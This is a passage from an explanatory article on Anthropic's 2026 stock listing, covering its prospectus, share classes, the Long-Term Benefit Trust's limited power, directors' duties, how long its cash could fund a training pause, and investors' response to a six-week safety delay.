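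Revenue depends on new models. In the draft, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Its customers can also leave quickly. Many of the largest have no long-term contract, according to the Swedish report *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* from Dagens PS. Five customers provided a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* from the Greek site newmoney.

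In a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but will pace development only if the rest of the industry does too. He also reads "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI with less and less human help, as the core of the business plan. Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. It also admits in the prospectus that models improving one another could arrive too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, and could pass on hard-to-find flaws.

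Anthropic is thus telling investors that it has to do something its own safety tests may not keep up with. This is the same logic as in the race models, and Anthropic is itself one of the companies competing.

### What the company's leaders say elsewhere

On 30 November, eleven days after the first trade, Amodei took a different tone in the essay announcing the six-week training delay, calling for legal limits on AI improving itself. Scripps News reported that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research later ones. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

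The essay and the prospectus can be reconciled, because a company that would lose by giving up self-improving AI alone has a reason to want a law that stops everyone. But Anthropic chose the six-week delay on its own, less than two weeks after selling shares on the basis of a prospectus that, in Mowshowitz's reading, ruled out unilateral pacing.

He thinks the prospectus understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, because the company wanted to look as normal as possible. The prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, whereas Anthropic's Evan Hubinger has publicly put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent. The essays may also overstate Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. It said its call for a slower pace was mainly about future models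 that could fully automate AI research. That is consistent with the essay's argument, but it also let Anthropic keep selling everything it had ready.

### Who controls the company

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them:

| Holder | Shares | What the holder can decide | Right to profits |
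|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One Class T share | Who fills four of the seven seats on the board | No |
| The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | One Class F share | 50.1 percent of the vote on all general matters, including the other three seats | No |
| The public and other ordinary shareholders | Class A | The remaining 49.9 percent of that vote | Yes |
| Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Class N | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
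| Employees other than the founders | Class E | A few special matters | No |

The Trust and the founders choose the directors, who appoint and supervise the chief executive. Even if all public shareholders voted together, they could not elect or remove any director against the founders' wishes, and they have no say over the four directors the Trust chooses.

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder who stays has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can decide most shareholder questions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that if the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders.

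The founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes however many new shares Anthropic issues, even if they sell their own. Anthropic can therefore keep raising money without giving investors control. OpenAI's founders, by contrast, had to renegotiate their company's structure several times to raise money. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that their interests may differ from those of the founders and the Trust, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

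### What the directors owe, and who can sue

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors must report to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has promoted this purpose.

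The law doesn't tell directors how much weight to give each interest. If they are well informed and have no conflict of interest, a court will accept any decision that a person of sound judgement could have approved. Directors are therefore well protected if they delay a profitable model, and also if they release a risky one after deciding that its benefits outweigh the danger.

Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Two percent of Anthropic would have been worth about $22 billion at the offer price, so the listing made such a suit far easier to bring. Many early employees probably own enough to sue alone. People outside the company have no such right, even though the directors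 are supposed to consider them. No attorney general supervises Anthropic's owners as a charity, as two do for OpenAI.

### How far the Trust's power goes

The Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to rely on its four directors to dismiss him, or replace them with people willing to do so. The prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management.

The Trust has also been slow to use the power it has. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that one of the four board seats the Trust fills fell vacant in May and was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other shareholders. Under the rules in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, so for at least four months the Trust's directors could not outvote the others.

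The Trust has so far chosen experienced managers and officials. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. They may be good at making sure a company follows its own procedures, but they seem less likely to overrule its researchers on whether a model is dangerous. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the Trust itself, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

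For years critics worried that investors could abolish the Trust. AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, complained in 2024 that stockholders could apparently overrule or change it and that Anthropic had not published the details. In June, Fortune (2026) still described a "kill switch" that a large majority of investors could use.

According to Mowshowitz, the structure Anthropic adopted for the listing lets the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which Anthropic distributes almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares that employees have pledged to charity. Staff who have promised to give their wealth away may be more willing than investors to accept a costly delay. But they also tend to trust the founders, so the Trust is now better protected from investors than from Anthropic's leadership. If the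 trustees' directors tried to remove Amodei for going too fast, he might well win the vote that followed, much as Sam Altman regained his job at OpenAI in 2023 with the support of his staff.

If the founders leave, the Class F share eventually lapses, along with the employees' special shares. The Trust would then be the strongest body in the company. The board would also split into three groups serving overlapping three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors in one election.

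### How long Anthropic could pay for a pause

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but most of this was an accounting charge caused by the increase in the company's value. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September.

But Anthropic had promised to pay about $895 billion for purchases and leases over the coming years, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion was due within 12 months, which is about four times what the company spent on operations in the third quarter.

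Suppose that revenue stopped completely on 30 September and Anthropic paid only these bills. Its cash would have lasted

131.8 / 69.8 = 1.9 years

or about 23 months. The listing and the private sale brought in roughly another $105 billion before fees, which makes about $237 billion in all and extends this to 41 months. But the bills grow. A slightly later version of the prospectus puts the total at $901 billion, of which about $452 billion falls due by the end of 2030, according to the German article *Anthropic-IPO*. If Anthropic pays the later bills evenly, they average about $117 billion a year from October 2027:

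| | Cash before the listing | Cash including the new money |
|---|---|---|
| Bills stay at $69.8 billion a year | 23 months | 41 months |
| Bills rise to $117 billion a year from October 2027 | 18 months | 29 months |

These figures leave out every other cost, including the salaries of about 5,300 employees, so the cash would actually run out sooner. They also assume a complete loss of revenue, which is far more extreme than any proposed pause, because a company that stops training can keep selling its existing models. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, about $68 billion a year, it would cover almost all of the first year's bills. From then until the end of 2030, the company would be short by about $160 billion, which its $237 billion would cover with some left for salaries. If revenue fell by half because customers moved to newer models elsewhere, the cash would last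 almost three and a half years, not counting other costs.

Anthropic could therefore afford to stop training for several months, and probably for a year. It would struggle with a pause of several years, which Holden Karnofsky thought the old Responsible Scaling Policy might require. Investors would react long before the cash ran out. They expected fast growth when they bought the shares, and Anthropic will probably need more of their money because it has signed contracts to spend several times the cash it holds.

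24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a Bulgarian summary of a Reuters report, says Anthropic's October filing listed at least $518 billion in computing commitments over ten years. About 80 percent of these commitments either cannot be cancelled or require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. The commitments include $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon.

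In an invented example, a delay would cost Anthropic $8 billion in later sales and idle chips that cost $6 billion to rent. The delay would cost only $2 billion if Anthropic could return the chips and stop paying for them, but the full $8 billion if it had to keep paying. Each long chip contract therefore makes a later pause more expensive, and the managers who sign it may be thinking only about securing enough chips.

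The company can reduce this cost by letting safety researchers use the idle chips, which it has already paid for, or by using them to serve customers. In the third quarter, Anthropic was so short of capacity that it bought $5 billion of short-term computing power at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and it blamed this for most of the operating loss. A training pause would save a company in that position some money at first, because it could buy less short-term computing power. The six-week delay may have cost less than it appeared to for the same reason, although Amodei called Anthropic's delays costly.

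### Whether investors reward caution

In the prospectus, Anthropic says it believes that "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI. The shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That added more than $190 billion to the value of existing shares. If the next model would have raised revenue by 5 percent, six weeks without it would cost roughly $400 million, so a rise of this size can hardly be a response to the delay. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* lists more likely causes, including a general recovery in AI stocks and Anthropic's expected entry into widely followed indexes, which would require some funds to buy the shares. It classes the delay as neutral news. The rise shows at most that investors did not punish a short delay.

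Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz thinks the company lost ground to OpenAI. He suggests several reasons, including weaker models and customers' objections to Anthropic retaining Fable users' data, a problem the company discusses in its prospectus. If he is right, this precaution reduced Anthropic's sales, though nobody has separated its effect from those of the other causes.

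SpaceX looks like a useful comparison because it owns xAI and listed in June 2026. Its prospectus has about 38 pages on risk. In the December 2025 AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic came first with a C+ and xAI received a D. SpaceX's shares opened 11 percent above their offer price, and Anthropic's opened 34 percent above theirs. One could take this as a sign that investors pay more for the careful company.

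The two listings differ in too many other ways to show how investors value safety. SpaceX's share price also reflects its rocket and satellite business, so it is a poor measure of investors' views on xAI, let alone on xAI's safety record. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year had grown from $2.6 billion to $33.2 billion, which would attract investors even if the company were careless. The listings were also five months apart, in different markets. A first-day jump also means that the sellers could have asked for more. Anthropic and its founders would have received about $28 billion more if they had sold the same shares at $111.50 instead of $83. SpaceX had the higher total value at the offer price, about $1.77 trillion compared with $1.5 trillion for Anthropic.

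Counting pages of risk warnings is no better as a measure of caution. Wang and Soni compared SpaceX's 38 pages, out of 277 in the main body (14 percent), with about 80 of 261 in Anthropic's draft (31 percent). But lawyers add warnings because a company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed, so a reckless company could write as many pages. Anthropic also had an untested ownership structure to explain.

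### Whether the listing protects the mission

People who trust Anthropic can point out that it has enough cash to delay a model for a long time and that no shareholder can replace its leaders for doing so. By the end of June it had raised $141 billion from investors and still held almost $132 billion. Anthropic first faced this choice within two weeks of the listing, when a newly listed company would usually be most anxious to please investors, and it delayed its next model.

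Doubters can point to the financial interests of the people who hold those votes. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a pause that lowered the share price by a quarter would cost each of them about $5 billion. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company, but the directors they elect can buy shares. Liddell, who sits on the safety committee, bought about $3.5 million worth the day after the listing, according to MarketBeat.

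Employees also have much more to lose for now. They could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, but most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, to sell the rest. A serious safety problem in April would come just before many of them could sell.

Amazon and Google may have influence over Anthropic even without general votes. Together they own 28 percent of the company and supply much of its computing power, and their cloud platforms brought in 47 percent of its revenue in 2025. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped defeat the board. Amazon and Google could not order Anthropic to release a model, but Anthropic would need their help to renegotiate its contracts during a long pause. As large shareholders, they would have some reason to keep the company in business.

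Anthropic warns in its prospectus that competition, rapid growth or the departure of senior people could pull it away from its mission and damage the culture it credits for its success. The share structure addresses only part of this risk. It prevents outside investors from forcing the founders to go faster, but if the founders come to believe they must, neither the public shareholders nor, probably, the Trust can stop them.

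The listing therefore makes Anthropic's caution depend more on the judgement of seven people. They have used their freedom once, for a short delay that the company could easily afford. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if the safety work is not good enough by January. An extension would be stronger evidence of caution, because rivals would have had time to pull ahead and investors could no longer treat the delay as a single postponement with a known end.
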